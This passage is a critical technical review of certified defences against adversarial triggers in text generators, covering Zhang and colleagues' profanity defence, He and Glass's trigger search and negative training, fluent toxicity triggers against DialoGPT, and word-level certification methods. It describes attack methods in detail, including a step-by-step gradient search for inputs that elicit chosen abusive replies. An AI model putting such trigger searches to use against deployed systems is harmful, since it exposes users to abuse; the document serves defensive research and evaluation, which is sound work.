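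The resulting pairs are noisy. Li and colleagues built four versions of the system, and human raters judged only 21% to 29% of the Yelp outputs good in grammar, content and sentiment, compared with 75% for rewrites by people. Zhang and colleagues don't say which version they used, but the model probably learned from many poor examples.

The experiment used 240,000 pairs for training, 1,000 for validation and 100 for testing. The generator was a small GRU, a type of recurrent network, with one encoder layer, one decoder layer and a hidden size of 256.

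To vary the amount of profanity in the training data, Zhang and colleagues used a public word list to find offensive pairs, then duplicated some of them until such pairs made up 0.5%, 1% or 3% (about 7,200 pairs) of the set. Duplication repeats the same expletives without adding new ones, so the three levels don't test whether PET works on a wider range of profanity.

The researchers used two attacks. One replaces words at random, and the other, Seq2Sick, searches for replacements that push a chosen word into the output. They compared their own defence with a word filter they call "data sanity". The filter doubles a profanity list by adding the nearest neighbours of each listed word in an embedding space, then deletes every word on the longer list from the model's output. It turned one attacked output into "food is , not worth at all".

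### How often the attacks succeeded

The main measure is the ratio of profanity (ROP), the share of generated sentences with at least one inappropriate token. Zhang and colleagues counted a sentence as profane if it contained a phrase from the public list. They also had three annotators look for inappropriate expressions, using the list as a reference, and checked the annotators' work with automatic filters. They don't report how often the annotators agreed or how disagreements were settled.

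| Profane training pairs | Random replacement, no defence | Seq2Sick, no defence | Seq2Sick, word filter | Seq2Sick, PET | Seq2Sick, PET and TRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 3% | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Random replacement hardly ever produced profanity, so the undefended model's high rates come from Seq2Sick's search and not from unusual input alone. These rates also suggest that rare, offensive words are nearly as easy to force into an output as the random keywords Cheng and colleagues used, even when only one training pair in 200 contains profanity.

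PET accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total reduction in ROP at every level. At 0.5%, for example, PET lowers ROP by 73 points, and TRT lowers it by another 6. Zhang and colleagues didn't report results for TRT alone because, they argue, it only keeps outputs from changing and so can't prevent profanity by itself. That is true of a model whose clean outputs are profane. But only TRT has a certificate, and testing it alone could have measured the property it certifies, by counting how often the output stayed the same under attack. ROP doesn't measure this, since a model could change every word of its output and still have an ROP of zero.

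The word filter's result is odd. Zhang and colleagues say only that they expanded "the original profanity vocabulary", which could mean the full public list or the 50 seed words that PET uses. If they started from the full list, no listed word could have survived the filter, and the annotators must have found unlisted profanity in more than 40 of the 100 sentences. If they started from the seed words, the filter was weak, and a longer list would have done better.

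The experiment also doesn't test PET's main selling point, that a few seed words can suppress a much wider range of profanity. The researchers took the seeds from the same list they used to judge the outputs. To test the claim, they needed to report results for seed words and other expletives separately, and to say which words Seq2Sick was trying to force. This matters because an attacker who knew the seeds could choose a word that isn't among them.

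Zhang and colleagues also write that the full defence gets less than 15% worse as profanity in the training data rises from 0.5% to 3%. This is correct in percentage points, since ROP rises by 7 points, but the number of successful attacks grows by almost half, from 15 to 22.

### What 100 sentences can resolve

A rate measured on 100 test sentences can differ noticeably from the rate on all such sentences. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared methods for computing error bars on small tests. The usual formula, which relies on a normal approximation, gave overly narrow intervals. In their simulations with 100 questions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For a single success rate, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval.

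Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, so we calculated 95% Wilson intervals. The interval is 9.3% to 23.3% for 15 successes in 100, and 14.2% to 30.0% for PET's 21 in 100. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 95% interval for the effect of adding TRT runs from 5 points worse to 17 points better. Sampling error could also explain either of the 5-point gains at the other two levels, taken alone.

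A paired comparison could be more precise, because both models presumably faced the same 100 sentences. Bowyer and colleagues recommend pairing for this reason. A paired test needs the number of sentences that changed from profane to clean and the number that changed the other way, but Zhang and colleagues published only the totals. In the best case for TRT, six sentences became clean at the 0.5% level and none became profane, and an exact test gives a p-value of 0.03. If seven became clean and one became profane, the p-value is 0.07. At the other two levels, the p-value is 0.06 even in the best case.

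TRT does better at all three levels, which is some evidence of a real effect. But the levels probably share the same test sentences, so they are not three independent experiments. Zhang and colleagues also appear to have trained each model only once. Training again with different random starting values might shift ROP by a few points, and the two defences differ by only that much.

PET's advantage over the word filter is much better supported. It is 17 to 23 points, which is more than two and a half standard errors at every level, even in an unpaired comparison. The gap between PET and no defence is around 70 points.

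### The cost in text quality

Zhang and colleagues used two automatic measures of quality. One is BLEU, which compares an output with a reference text. For each sequence length from one to four words, it calculates the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. It then combines the four shares and penalises outputs that are too short. Higher scores are better, and 100 is a perfect match.

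Perplexity is meant to capture fluency, and lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to each token of the output given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. A perplexity of 22 means the language model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 22 equally likely tokens.

| Measure | Model | 0.5% profane pairs | 1% | 3% |
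|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Undefended | 15.9 | 15.5 | 15.6 |
| | PET and TRT | 13.1 | 13.7 | 13.0 |
| Perplexity | Undefended | 22.4 | 21.9 | 22.7 |
| | PET and TRT | 35.4 | 37.2 | 33.6 |

On average, BLEU falls from about 15.7 to 13.3 and perplexity rises from 22.3 to 35.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the defence doesn't significantly affect quality, citing the loss of about two BLEU points. They don't discuss the rise in perplexity, which is harder to dismiss because it makes a typical nine-token sentence about 60 times less probable under the language model. They also give no quality figures for PET alone, so we can't tell how much of the loss in quality comes from TRT, which adds only five or six points of protection.

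How much these numbers mean is another matter. Suppose the reference for the review line is "food is always awful no matter what i order ." The defended model's "food is always a complete waste of money ." is a good rewrite, but it has no four-word sequence in common with the reference, so its BLEU score as a single sentence is zero. Copying the input word for word, with "amazing" still in place, scores 66. (Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, which avoids the zeros but still rewards copying.)

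Li and colleagues compared seven style-transfer systems on Yelp. One of the two systems with the highest BLEU score, 11.8, mostly paraphrased its input, and a classifier found the intended sentiment in only 8.7% of its outputs. A system that retrieved existing sentences got the sentiment right 95.4% of the time, but its BLEU score was 0.4. BLEU correlated strongly with human ratings of content preservation (rank correlation 0.94) but had almost no relation to ratings of grammar.

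Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, found even weaker agreement. For English sentiment transfer, BLEU correlated at only 0.24 with human ratings of content, and GPT-2 perplexity correlated at 0.13 with ratings of fluency. They computed this BLEU against the input sentence, but measures that used a reference generally did worse. Their outputs came from much stronger generators than a one-layer GRU, and a GRU's mistakes may be easier to detect with perplexity.

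According to Mukherjee and colleagues, a test of style transfer normally covers whether the style changed, whether the content survived, and whether the text is fluent. Zhang and colleagues leave out the first. The task was to make text negative, but they don't report how many of the defended model's outputs were negative. They also don't name the language model used to compute perplexity or say where the BLEU references came from. If the references were the other halves of the artificial pairs, BLEU measured agreement with another program's rewrites, most of which may have been poor.

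The two sample inputs that Zhang and colleagues print don't settle the question. One is the familiar line about food. The other, "and the pizza was cold , greasy , and generally quite awful .", is already negative, perhaps because a three-star review counts as positive and can still contain a harsh sentence. Under attack, the defended model produced "and the chicken was bland", which is polite and fluent but replaces the pizza with chicken. The paper doesn't show the altered input or the model's clean output, so the attack may have introduced the chicken, or the model may have failed to preserve the subject.

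### Successful attacks inside the radius

To check the certificate, Zhang and colleagues measured how far each successful Seq2Sick attack had moved the encoded representation h. They report that 87%, 91% and 89% of these attacks, at the three levels respectively, had moved h beyond the certified radius. They interpret this "overwhelming majority" as support for their theory.

If the certificate is sound, every attack that changes the output must lie outside the certified radius, since a single one inside it would disprove the theorem.

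There were few such attacks. The fully defended model produced profanity in 15, 19 and 22 of the 100 sentences. If two successful attacks at each level fell inside the radius, the shares outside would be 13/15, 17/19 and 20/22, or 87%, 89% and 91%. The published percentages are 87%, 91% and 89%, the same figures with the last two swapped. No whole number of attacks out of 19 gives 91%, and none out of 22 gives 89%, so Zhang and colleagues may have swapped two columns or used a separate set of attacks. Either way, about six of the 56 successful attacks seem to have fallen inside the radius.

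Several things could have put them there.

| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The formula gives too large a radius | Average the decoder over very many noise samples at each attacked h and see whether its output still changes |
| Too few noise samples made the estimated probabilities inaccurate | Recompute the radii with more samples and a stated confidence level |
| The outputs came from one run of the decoder, not from the average that the theorem covers | Repeat the attacks on the averaged decoder |
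| The radius belonged to one token, not to the whole sentence | Use the smallest radius over all tokens, including the end marker |
| The shift and the radius were in different units | Measure both as Euclidean distances |
| The clean output was already profane | Compare the outputs before and after the attack |

Under the last explanation, the certificate would still hold, because the output was already profane and didn't change. The 1% rate under random replacement suggests that clean outputs are rarely profane. If so, this explanation could account for a few cases at most.

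The fourth is easy to overlook because the theorem covers only one decoding step. An attack that stays within the radius of the token that becomes an expletive can still succeed by first changing an earlier token whose radius is smaller.

The fifth is possible because the framework uses cosine distance in training and Euclidean distance in the proof. If an attack moves h by a Euclidean distance of 0.6 and the radius is 0.4, the attack is outside the radius. But the cosine distance between h before and after the attack is only 0.18, and anyone comparing that number with 0.4 would record the attack as inside.

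The faults in the proof make the first explanation plausible, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether it is correct. The raw data could be enough, since only about six sentences need checking.

Even a result of 100% would have shown little about how useful the certificate is, because every successful attack would lie outside the radius if every radius were zero. The attacks that stayed inside the radius, whether or not they succeeded, are more informative. Two successes among ten such attacks would mean that the guarantee failed 20% of the time, while two among eighty would mean 2.5%. Zhang and colleagues report neither the total number of attacks inside the radius nor the size of any radius.

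A rough calculation suggests the radii were small. If h consists of ten vectors of equal length and an attack replaces two of them with unrelated vectors, h moves by about 0.63. In a real encoder the other eight shift too, so the distance could be somewhat larger. The published formula, read with the normal distribution, can give a confident token a radius of 1.46, which few attacks of this kind would exceed. Since most successful attacks exceeded their radius, the typical radius was probably well below 1.46.

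### Tests still missing

Papers on smoothed image classifiers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius r. A version for this task would count a sentence only if its clean output is negative, faithful to the review and free of profanity, and its certified radius is at least r. Plotting the share of sentences counted against r would show how much protection the model offers.

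The attack may also have been too weak. Seq2Sick follows the gradients of an ordinary decoder, whereas an attack on a smoothed decoder should average over the noise used for smoothing. Zhang and colleagues don't say that they adapted Seq2Sick in this way. They also don't say whether they ran it on each defended model or reused altered sentences that had worked on the undefended one, which would be a much easier test for the defences to pass. With a stronger white-box attack on large language models, Chen and colleagues reduced the robustness of most typical defences to nearly 0%.

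An attacker can also try more than one expletive. If each attempt succeeded 15% of the time and the attempts were independent, five attempts would succeed on 56% of sentences. The attempts are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure is probably lower. The published ROP doesn't show how many target words the attack tried.

Both attacks in the experiment only replace words. The tests never include inserted triggers, which Zhang and colleagues describe as part of the threat.

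Zhang and colleagues say that their method doesn't depend on the architecture, but they tested it only on the GRU, not on larger models. Cheng and colleagues found a transformer harder to attack than a recurrent network, so both the undefended rate and the benefit of the defence could be different for a transformer. Smoothing a large decoder would also take far more computation.

No one seems to have replicated the method or used it since. Zhang and colleagues link to the Yelp data and the profanity list but not to any code, and they omit several settings that anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess. The figures therefore describe one small model from 2021 on one task.

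## Evidence from dialogue systems

Zhang and colleagues mention a dialogue experiment in their abstract, but neither the published paper nor its appendix includes one. The introduction refers to a single "realworld dataset". The rows of the text-quality table are labeled "on Yelp", which would be unnecessary if there had never been another dataset. The researchers may have cut a dialogue experiment from an earlier draft and left the abstract unchanged.

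No supplement, thesis or code with the dialogue results has turned up. The ACL Anthology's record for Zhang and colleagues lists a PDF but no supplement or software, and the University at Buffalo's record repeats the abstract and adds no data.

Dialogue matters because a chatbot's users can type anything, and some will try to make it abusive, as some did with Tay. The available evidence comes from researchers who searched for triggers or trained models to resist them, but did not prove that a defence works.

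### Searching for an input that triggers a whole sentence

He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, asked whether any input could make an encoder-decoder dialogue model give a malicious reply. Unlike Seq2Sick, which starts from a real sentence and forces a keyword into the output, they picked a complete reply, such as "i will kill you", and accepted any input of up to 15 words that produced it. They didn't require the input to resemble a real message, because an assistant shouldn't abuse people whatever they type. A certified radius can't rule out such triggers, since it covers only inputs close to a given one.

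They trained models on three corpora. Ubuntu contains technical support chats (16 million words of training text), and Switchboard contains telephone conversations on set topics (1.2 million words). The speakers in both are mostly friendly. OpenSubtitles contains film subtitles (36 million words), including many aggressive lines. The models were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with one hidden layer of 600 units. For each corpus, they trained one model with attention and one that passed only the encoder's last vector to the decoder.

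The target list started with 200 handwritten malicious sentences, which the researchers extended to 1,000 with simple additions, such as changing "shut up" to "oh shut up" and "well shut up". The targets are therefore far from independent, and an input that triggers one variant may come close to triggering the others.

For a target y with m tokens, the search looks for an input x that minimises

L(x; y) = −(1/m) Σ log P(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x),

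which is low when the model finds every word of the target likely. It works on one word of the input at a time.

1. Start from a random input.
2. At the first position, use the gradient to pick the 100 vocabulary words that seem most likely to reduce L.
3. Try each of them there and keep the best.
4. Do the same at every other position, then start again from the first. Stop when a full pass brings no improvement, or after 50 passes.
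5. Repeat the search from ten random starting points and keep the best result.

The search adds a second term to L to find triggers that a person might plausibly type. This term is low when a language model assigns high probability to the input.

One pass of the search over 15 words takes 1,500 runs of the model. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words there are about 10⁶⁷ inputs of that length, so the search can easily miss a trigger. He and Glass measured how often this happens by searching for triggers for 500 ordinary replies. The Ubuntu models had produced these replies under greedy decoding, so each was known to have a trigger. The search found a trigger for 82.8% of the replies in the model with attention and 65% in the model without it.

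An earlier search over continuous vectors instead of words produced 7.2% of the malicious replies on Ubuntu under greedy decoding, but the vectors didn't correspond to real words. A similar search, with its results rounded to real words, found nothing, even for ordinary replies. A certificate over vectors has to account for harmful non-word vectors even if no typed sentence can reach them, which may make its radius unnecessarily small.

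### Three kinds of hit

He and Glass count a target as hit in three ways. A target is a *greedy hit* if the model produces exactly that sentence under greedy decoding. It is an *average hit* if its average log-probability per word is at least as high as the average for the human replies in the test data, and a *minimum hit* if every word reaches that threshold. The table gives the share of the 1,000 malicious targets for which the search found a trigger. In the last two columns, the trigger also had to be about as likely under a language model as a typical sentence from the corpus.

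| Corpus and model | Greedy hit | Average hit | Minimum hit | Average hit, fluent trigger | Minimum hit, fluent trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, last vector | 0% | 53.9% | 13.6% | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| Ubuntu, attention | 0% | 57.7% | 16.7% | 49.2% | 10.2% |
| Switchboard, last vector | 0% | 18.9% | 0% | 18.7% | 0% |
| Switchboard, attention | 0% | 20.8% | 0.1% | 19.6% | 0% |
| OpenSubtitles, last vector | 3% | 72.9% | 29.4% | 59.4% | 8.8% |
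| OpenSubtitles, attention | 6.6% | 73.5% | 29.4% | 60.8% | 9.8% |

A target counts as a hit if its probability reaches a set threshold, so the average hit rate of 74% doesn't measure how often the model is abusive. For the Ubuntu model without attention, the threshold is a log-probability of −3.95 per word, or a probability of about 1 in 52. If "shut up" only just reached it, the model would produce that reply about once in 140,000 samples, since it has three tokens including the end marker. "i will kill you", with five tokens, would come up about once in 380 million. A particular human reply of the same length is typically just as rare, because the model spreads probability over a huge number of possible sentences.

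The hit rates therefore show that, given the right input, the model assigns many malicious sentences probabilities as high as those of human ones. They don't measure the total probability of abuse, which would require adding up the probabilities of all abusive replies, including those not on any list.

When He and Glass halved the required probability per word, the average hit rate for the attention models rose from 57.7% to 79.2% on Ubuntu and from 20.8% to 45% on Switchboard. They conclude that if it takes T samples to get a proper reply of L words, about T × 2ᴸ samples will produce a malicious one, which is 32 times as many for a five-word reply.

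Many of the malicious replies don't come from malicious training text. Of the Ubuntu targets that had a minimum hit with a fluent trigger, more than 70% never appear in the training data, even as part of a longer sentence. Ubuntu users often write about "killing" a process, and some joke that a relative will kill them for wiping a computer. A model can learn to write "i will kill you" from such examples without learning that it is acceptable only as a joke. Cleaning the corpus or voting across shards would not reliably prevent this, since there may be no bad example to remove or outvote.

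The search could not make the models produce arbitrary text. On a list of 500 random strings of common words, it had no hits of any kind, even with the lower threshold. He and Glass suggest that the decoder, which works much like a language model, resists ungrammatical output.

### What a top-token certificate would cover

Under greedy decoding, the search found no malicious targets on Ubuntu or Switchboard and only a few on OpenSubtitles. Seq2Sick nearly always succeeded against the undefended model in the Yelp experiment, but the criterion for success there was looser. A Yelp attack succeeded if one listed word appeared anywhere in the output, while a greedy hit requires the whole reply to match a chosen sentence. The Yelp training data also contained profanity. The dialogue results therefore suggest that exact malicious sentences are hard to force from a model trained on friendly text,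 but they don't rule out other insults.

He and Glass checked every possible input for one toy model, which amounts to a proof by enumeration. The model reads one word of up to six characters and predicts the spelling of the next word. With 33 possible characters, it has about 1.3 billion possible inputs. None of them produced any of 500 malicious strings as the complete output under greedy decoding, but for the version without attention, 0.36% of the strings appeared inside a longer output.

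A top-token certificate covers only greedy decoding, under which these dialogue models were already hard to trigger. Dialogue systems usually sample instead. Suppose a trigger raises the probability that a reply begins with "shut" from 0.0001 to 0.02, while "i" remains the most probable first word at 0.4. The certificate still holds, but one in fifty sampled replies now begins with "shut".

Even under greedy decoding, the certified radii would probably be small, because a message can have many reasonable replies. If the averaged probabilities of the top two tokens are 0.2 and 0.15, the Gaussian formula gives a radius of only 0.10σ.

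### Negative training

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, turned their search into a defence. They wrote a training list of 500 malicious sentences and a test list of 500 similar ones, with no sentence on both lists. For example, "i will kill you" is on the training list and "i 'm going to kill you" is on the test list. The method searches for a trigger for each training target. As long as that trigger still produces a hit, it alternates two updates to the model's parameters θ:

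θ ← θ − α ∇ log P(malicious target | trigger)

θ ← θ + αλ ∇ log P(real reply | real message)

Here α is the step size, and λ is 0.1 for Ubuntu and 1 for the other corpora. The first update makes the malicious reply less likely after the trigger, and the second preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. The researchers went through the list 20 times, searching for new triggers each time.

This avoids the gradient problem in PET, because the probability of a fixed sentence changes smoothly with the parameters.

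The table gives hit rates on the test list, with no fluency requirement for the triggers. The longer training lists add machine-made paraphrases of the original 500 sentences.

| Corpus (kind of hit) | Before training | 500 training targets | 1,000 training targets | 2,500 training targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu (minimum) | 12.6% | 2% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Switchboard (average) | 27.6% | 13.4% | 5% | 2.6% |
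| OpenSubtitles (minimum) | 36.6% | 12.2% | 7% | 6% |

The method generalises to sentences worded differently from those on the training list, and paraphrases help a lot. Training had little effect on normal performance. With 2,500 targets, perplexity on human replies rose from 59.5 to 62.1 on Ubuntu, from 42.8 to 43.5 on Switchboard and from 70.8 to 74.1 on OpenSubtitles. These figures measure how well the model predicts human text, so they aren't comparable with the Yelp perplexities, which are measured on the model's own output. For ordinary inputs, the ten best beam search replies before and after training overlapped by more than 90%.

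The negative update sometimes made common words in the malicious sentences, such as "you" and "i", too unlikely in ordinary text. He and Glass fixed this by exempting six such words and the end marker from the update, so in "i hate you" it applies only to "hate".

The 0% on Ubuntu is a strong result, but the same search produced both the training examples and the test score. That search had missed 17% to 35% of the ordinary replies known to have triggers, and a different method might find triggers that it overlooks. Training on a target also stops as soon as the target no longer counts as a hit, so its probability may be just below the threshold, and a user who keeps sampling would then see it almost as often as before.

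### Fluent triggers and masking

Many triggers are gibberish, so a system can detect them by checking how likely the input is under a language model. Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues therefore looked for triggers that fit into a normal conversation (*Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, 2022). They tested DialoGPT-small, a decoder-only model, so their numbers apply to encoder-decoders only by analogy. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations between two copies of the model. Half began with a neutral topic and half with one from Reddit, and one copy attacked the other on the third turn.

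An older attack puts a fixed string of six tokens at the start of the attacker's message. This is an insertion, a kind of change the Yelp experiment did not test. Mehrabi and colleagues' method uses a single trigger word. The attacking model generates ten candidate messages by continuing from that word and the conversation so far, and the attacker sends the one that toxicity classifiers score as most toxic. These messages had an average perplexity of about 160, compared with about 10 million for the older attack and 39 for conversations without an attack. Human raters judged about 20% of the replies toxic under each attack.

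The fluent messages were themselves toxic, though, averaging 0.61 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, while the replies averaged 0.21. When the attacker sent the least toxic candidate instead, the averages were 0.10 for messages and 0.11 for replies, and the attack was the least effective of those tested. A filter on incoming messages might therefore stop many of the strongest attacks, even though their wording is natural.

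The defence checks each reply with the classifier Toxic-bert. If the reply is toxic, one attribution tool identifies the word in it that contributed most to the verdict, and a second finds the word in the attacker's message that contributed most to that word in the reply. The system masks the word in the message, generates a new reply and repeats the process if that reply is still toxic. Masking one word was enough for most attacks, and none needed more than three.

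The defence left no replies that Toxic-bert classified as toxic, but this is close to guaranteed because the system keeps trying until Toxic-bert classifies the result as non-toxic. Mehrabi and colleagues also ran one round of the defence on GPT-2 with 100,000 prompts known to elicit toxic text. Toxic outputs fell by 81% as measured by Toxic-bert, but by only 31% and 23% as measured by two classifiers that the defence had not used, which are a better test. One round reduced toxic replies by 70% against attacks written by people, which had worked in 10% of cases.

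For comparison, the researchers masked the attacker's actual trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know. This prevented 71% of the toxic replies to the older attack and 75% of those to the fluent one. Masking the trigger doesn't always make a message harmless because the attacking model continues the message after the trigger, and the continuation can itself be provocative.

A simpler defence replaces any reply the classifier flags with a stock sentence that changes the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics. This also scored 100%, but human raters found the new replies much less relevant. Its robustness is still the easiest to prove. If the classifier accepts all the stock replies, no input can make the system send a reply that the classifier rejects. The proof does not cover abusive replies that the classifier accepts.

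### What a certified dialogue test would need

A test of a certified dialogue system should use the same sampling method as the deployed system and certify a limit on the probability of an unacceptable reply. For a single input, it takes about 3,000 samples without an abusive reply to show with 95% confidence that the rate of such replies is below 1 in 1,000. Chen (2025) names the probabilistic nature of language models as a source of security concerns in the dissertation *Security Enhancements for LLM-Based Chatbots*.

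Smoothing could help here if the noise were Gaussian, because the same argument that protects the top token also limits how much probability any other set of tokens can gain. Suppose the unwanted tokens have a total averaged probability of 0.0001 at one step. If h moves by σ, their total can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.0001) + 1), or about 0.33%. For a reply of ten tokens, the chance of at least one unwanted token would be at most 3.3%, provided the limit of 0.0001 held in every context that sampling could produce, which would be the hard part to prove.

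The test can't require the reply to stay the same, because "i have no idea" and "what is the problem ?" may both be acceptable answers to the same message. It has to certify validity and measure usefulness separately. A simple check from He and Glass's second study is the share of replies that are identical to the most frequent one. This share was around 30% for their models before they trained the models to avoid such repetition.

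The test also has to cover whole conversations. He and Glass gave their models only the previous sentence, while Mehrabi and colleagues attacked only once, after two turns of conversation. A real attacker can try again with every message, and each reply becomes part of the input for the next. Probability caps add up across replies as they do across tokens, so a 1% cap on each reply, whatever came before it, allows up to 5% over five replies. Any limit on the attacker's edits should also apply to the full history, because one trigger word in each of five messages puts five in the model's input.

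Finally, a person or an automated system has to judge complete replies in context. Targets on He and Glass's lists include "no one will help you" and "you have no money", which contain no profanity and would pass the word list used for Yelp. A filter that blocked "kill" would catch "i will kill you" but also ordinary advice about stopping a process. The judgment also depends on the user's previous message, since "yes, you are right" is cruel if the user has just written "i am worthless".

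*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) trains a detector of offensive language in dialogue over several rounds, in which people try to break it. A certificate based on such a detector would repeat the detector's mistakes, so the test should score replies with a different classifier and human raters. Human judgments are noisy too. In Mehrabi and colleagues' study of attacks, the raters' agreement on toxicity was 0.53 to 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

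## Guarantees counted in changed or inserted tokens

A developer can't tell from a radius in h how many words an attacker would have to add to a message. Several other methods measure the radius in words. Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, which output one label, and the methods are difficult to apply when the output is a rewritten sentence.

### Interval bound propagation

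Interval bound propagation replaces each number in a network's calculation with a range that must contain it. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, applied the method to text. They give each input word a list of permitted replacements, drawn from the eight words closest to it in meaning. If φ(w) is the vector for word w, then coordinate j of the input vector at position i lies between

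ℓᵢⱼ = the smallest φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = the largest φ(w)ⱼ,

taken over the original word and its permitted replacements. Suppose the first coordinate is 0.3 for "amazing", 0.1 for "great" and 0.6 for "superb". The range is then 0.1 to 0.6. The ranges for all coordinates form a box around the permitted words.

The method uses these ranges to compute new ones at each layer. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the top of the range for inputs with positive weights and the bottom for inputs with negative weights. For a product of two numbers, the method multiplies the ends of their ranges in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. A softmax probability is highest when its own score is at the top of its range and all the others are at the bottom. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted combination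 of replacements can change the prediction.

A single pass covers every combination of replacements, and in one test the median film review had 10³¹ combinations. A convolutional network was provably right on 74.2% of these reviews under every combination. Jia and colleagues' attack left it right on 75.0%, so the bound was almost exact. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours. These results required training that minimises the worst loss the ranges allow along with the ordinary loss. This training reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. After ordinary training, the method could certify only 0.1% of reviews, so it would be of little use on an existing generator.

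Applied to an encoder, the method would supply the bound that the 2021 framework lacks, on how far edits can move h. If entry j of h stays between ℓⱼ and uⱼ, then

‖h′ − h‖ ≤ √(Σ max(uⱼ − hⱼ, hⱼ − ℓⱼ)²).

The result must be smaller than the radius within which the decoder is safe. For the ten-token review line, h has 2,560 entries, and the best possible radius for centred noise at κ = 1,000 is about 0.08. If every entry could move equally far, each would have to stay within 0.0016 of its original value. A typical entry is about 0.02, so the encoder's ranges could extend only about 8% of that value to either side. One could also continue the ranges through the decoder to the logits, which would make the noise unnecessary.

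The ranges become looser with depth because the method treats numbers as independent even when they aren't. Suppose a layer turns a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Two such layers give back exactly a and b. The method doesn't account for both intermediate numbers coming from the same a and b, so each layer widens the ranges by a factor of √2. After ten layers they are 32 times too wide. Jia and colleagues suspect that this kind of growth affects recurrent networks, whose calculations form long chains. Their LSTM was provably right on 63.0% of reviews, and their convolutional network on 74.2%. An encoder-decoder has an even longer chain because the decoder adds a step for every output token. Jia and colleagues call it an open question whether the method can give useful bounds for tasks such as translation.

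The permitted replacements also exclude most triggers. Nearly half of the 50,000 words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary had no permitted replacement, whereas the Seq2Sick attack replaced "korea" with "detectives". Permitting every word as a replacement would stretch the box to cover the whole vocabulary and probably make the bounds useless. The method doesn't cover insertions, which Jia and colleagues leave to future work.

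### Deleting tokens at random

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) is a form of randomised smoothing that covers insertions. It makes many copies of the input and deletes each token in each copy independently with probability q. The classifier labels every copy, and the method returns the most common label.

The insertion case needs only a short proof. Suppose an attacker adds r tokens to x, giving x′. In a random copy of x′, all r added tokens disappear with probability qʳ. When they do, what remains is distributed exactly like a random copy of x, so the winning label A gets its original share p_A of these copies. Even if every other copy votes against A,

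p_A(x′) ≥ qʳ p_A(x).

Label A is sure to win while its share of the votes stays above one half. With q = 0.9 and p_A = 0.95, six added tokens leave it with at least 50.5%, but with seven the bound drops to 45.4%. The certificate therefore covers up to six insertions, whatever the tokens are and wherever the attacker puts them.

If the attacker replaces r tokens instead, the original tokens at those positions must also disappear. The bound becomes p_A(x) − (1 − qʳ), which allows five replacements. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit covers any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements.

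These figures apply when the system takes the vote on the clean text. In deployment, it takes the vote on the text that arrives, which may already contain a trigger. Suppose 95% of the copies of that text vote for A, and someone made the text by adding r tokens to a clean one. Then at least a share qʳ of the copies are random copies of the clean text. Only 5% of all copies voted against A, so at most 0.05/qʳ of the votes on the clean text go against A. This share stays below one half for up to 21 added tokens, and within that limit the clean text would also have produced A, whether A is polite or not.

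The published table of radii counts edits from the altered text back to the original. For a vote on clean text, the row for deletions therefore covers inserted triggers.

Huang and colleagues first tested the method on malware detection, where the tokens are the bytes of a program. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, the detector was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. The median certified radius was 137 bytes. The programs were typically around 250,000 bytes long, so more than a thousand bytes usually remained after deletion.

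*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to text and to more than two classes. It made 5,000 copies of each text, deleting whole words at random, and certified each radius with 95% confidence. The radius counts any mixture of edits.

| Task (average length) | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, AG-News (38 words) | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 words |
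| Film reviews, IMDB (231 words) | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words |
| Spam, SpamAssassin (228 words) | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news, LUN (270 words) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news, SatNews (385 words) | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 words |

A spam message usually still looks like spam after nine-tenths of its words are removed. Classification accuracy drops more for film reviews, where Huang and colleagues suggest that a single word such as "not" can matter more.

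### Deletion and the decoder

The proof also applies to a single decoding step, with the next token as the label. The encoder processes each shortened copy of the review, and the decoder predicts the next token from each copy, given the same output so far. Each prediction counts as one vote. A token with 95% of the votes at q = 0.9 would still win after six insertions. As before, the radius for the whole sentence is the smallest radius at any of its steps.

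This certificate does not require a distance between representations of different lengths, which is undefined. It also holds no matter how strongly attention would favour the trigger, because the proof relies on copies that do not contain the trigger. As with Gaussian smoothing, each output token needs many decoder runs, in this case 5,000.

However, the method deletes the text that the generator is supposed to rewrite. At q = 0.9, a 15-word review keeps 1.5 words on average, and 21% of its copies are empty. The ten-token line about food keeps one token on average, and 35% of its copies are empty. The word "food" is missing from 90% of the line's copies, so the decoder's input usually doesn't indicate that the review is about food.

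Lowering the deletion rate q doesn't solve the problem. One added token remains in a share 1 − q of the copies, and in the worst case the attacker controls the votes of all those copies. Certifying robustness to even one inserted token therefore requires q above one half, and deleting at that rate removes most of the review.

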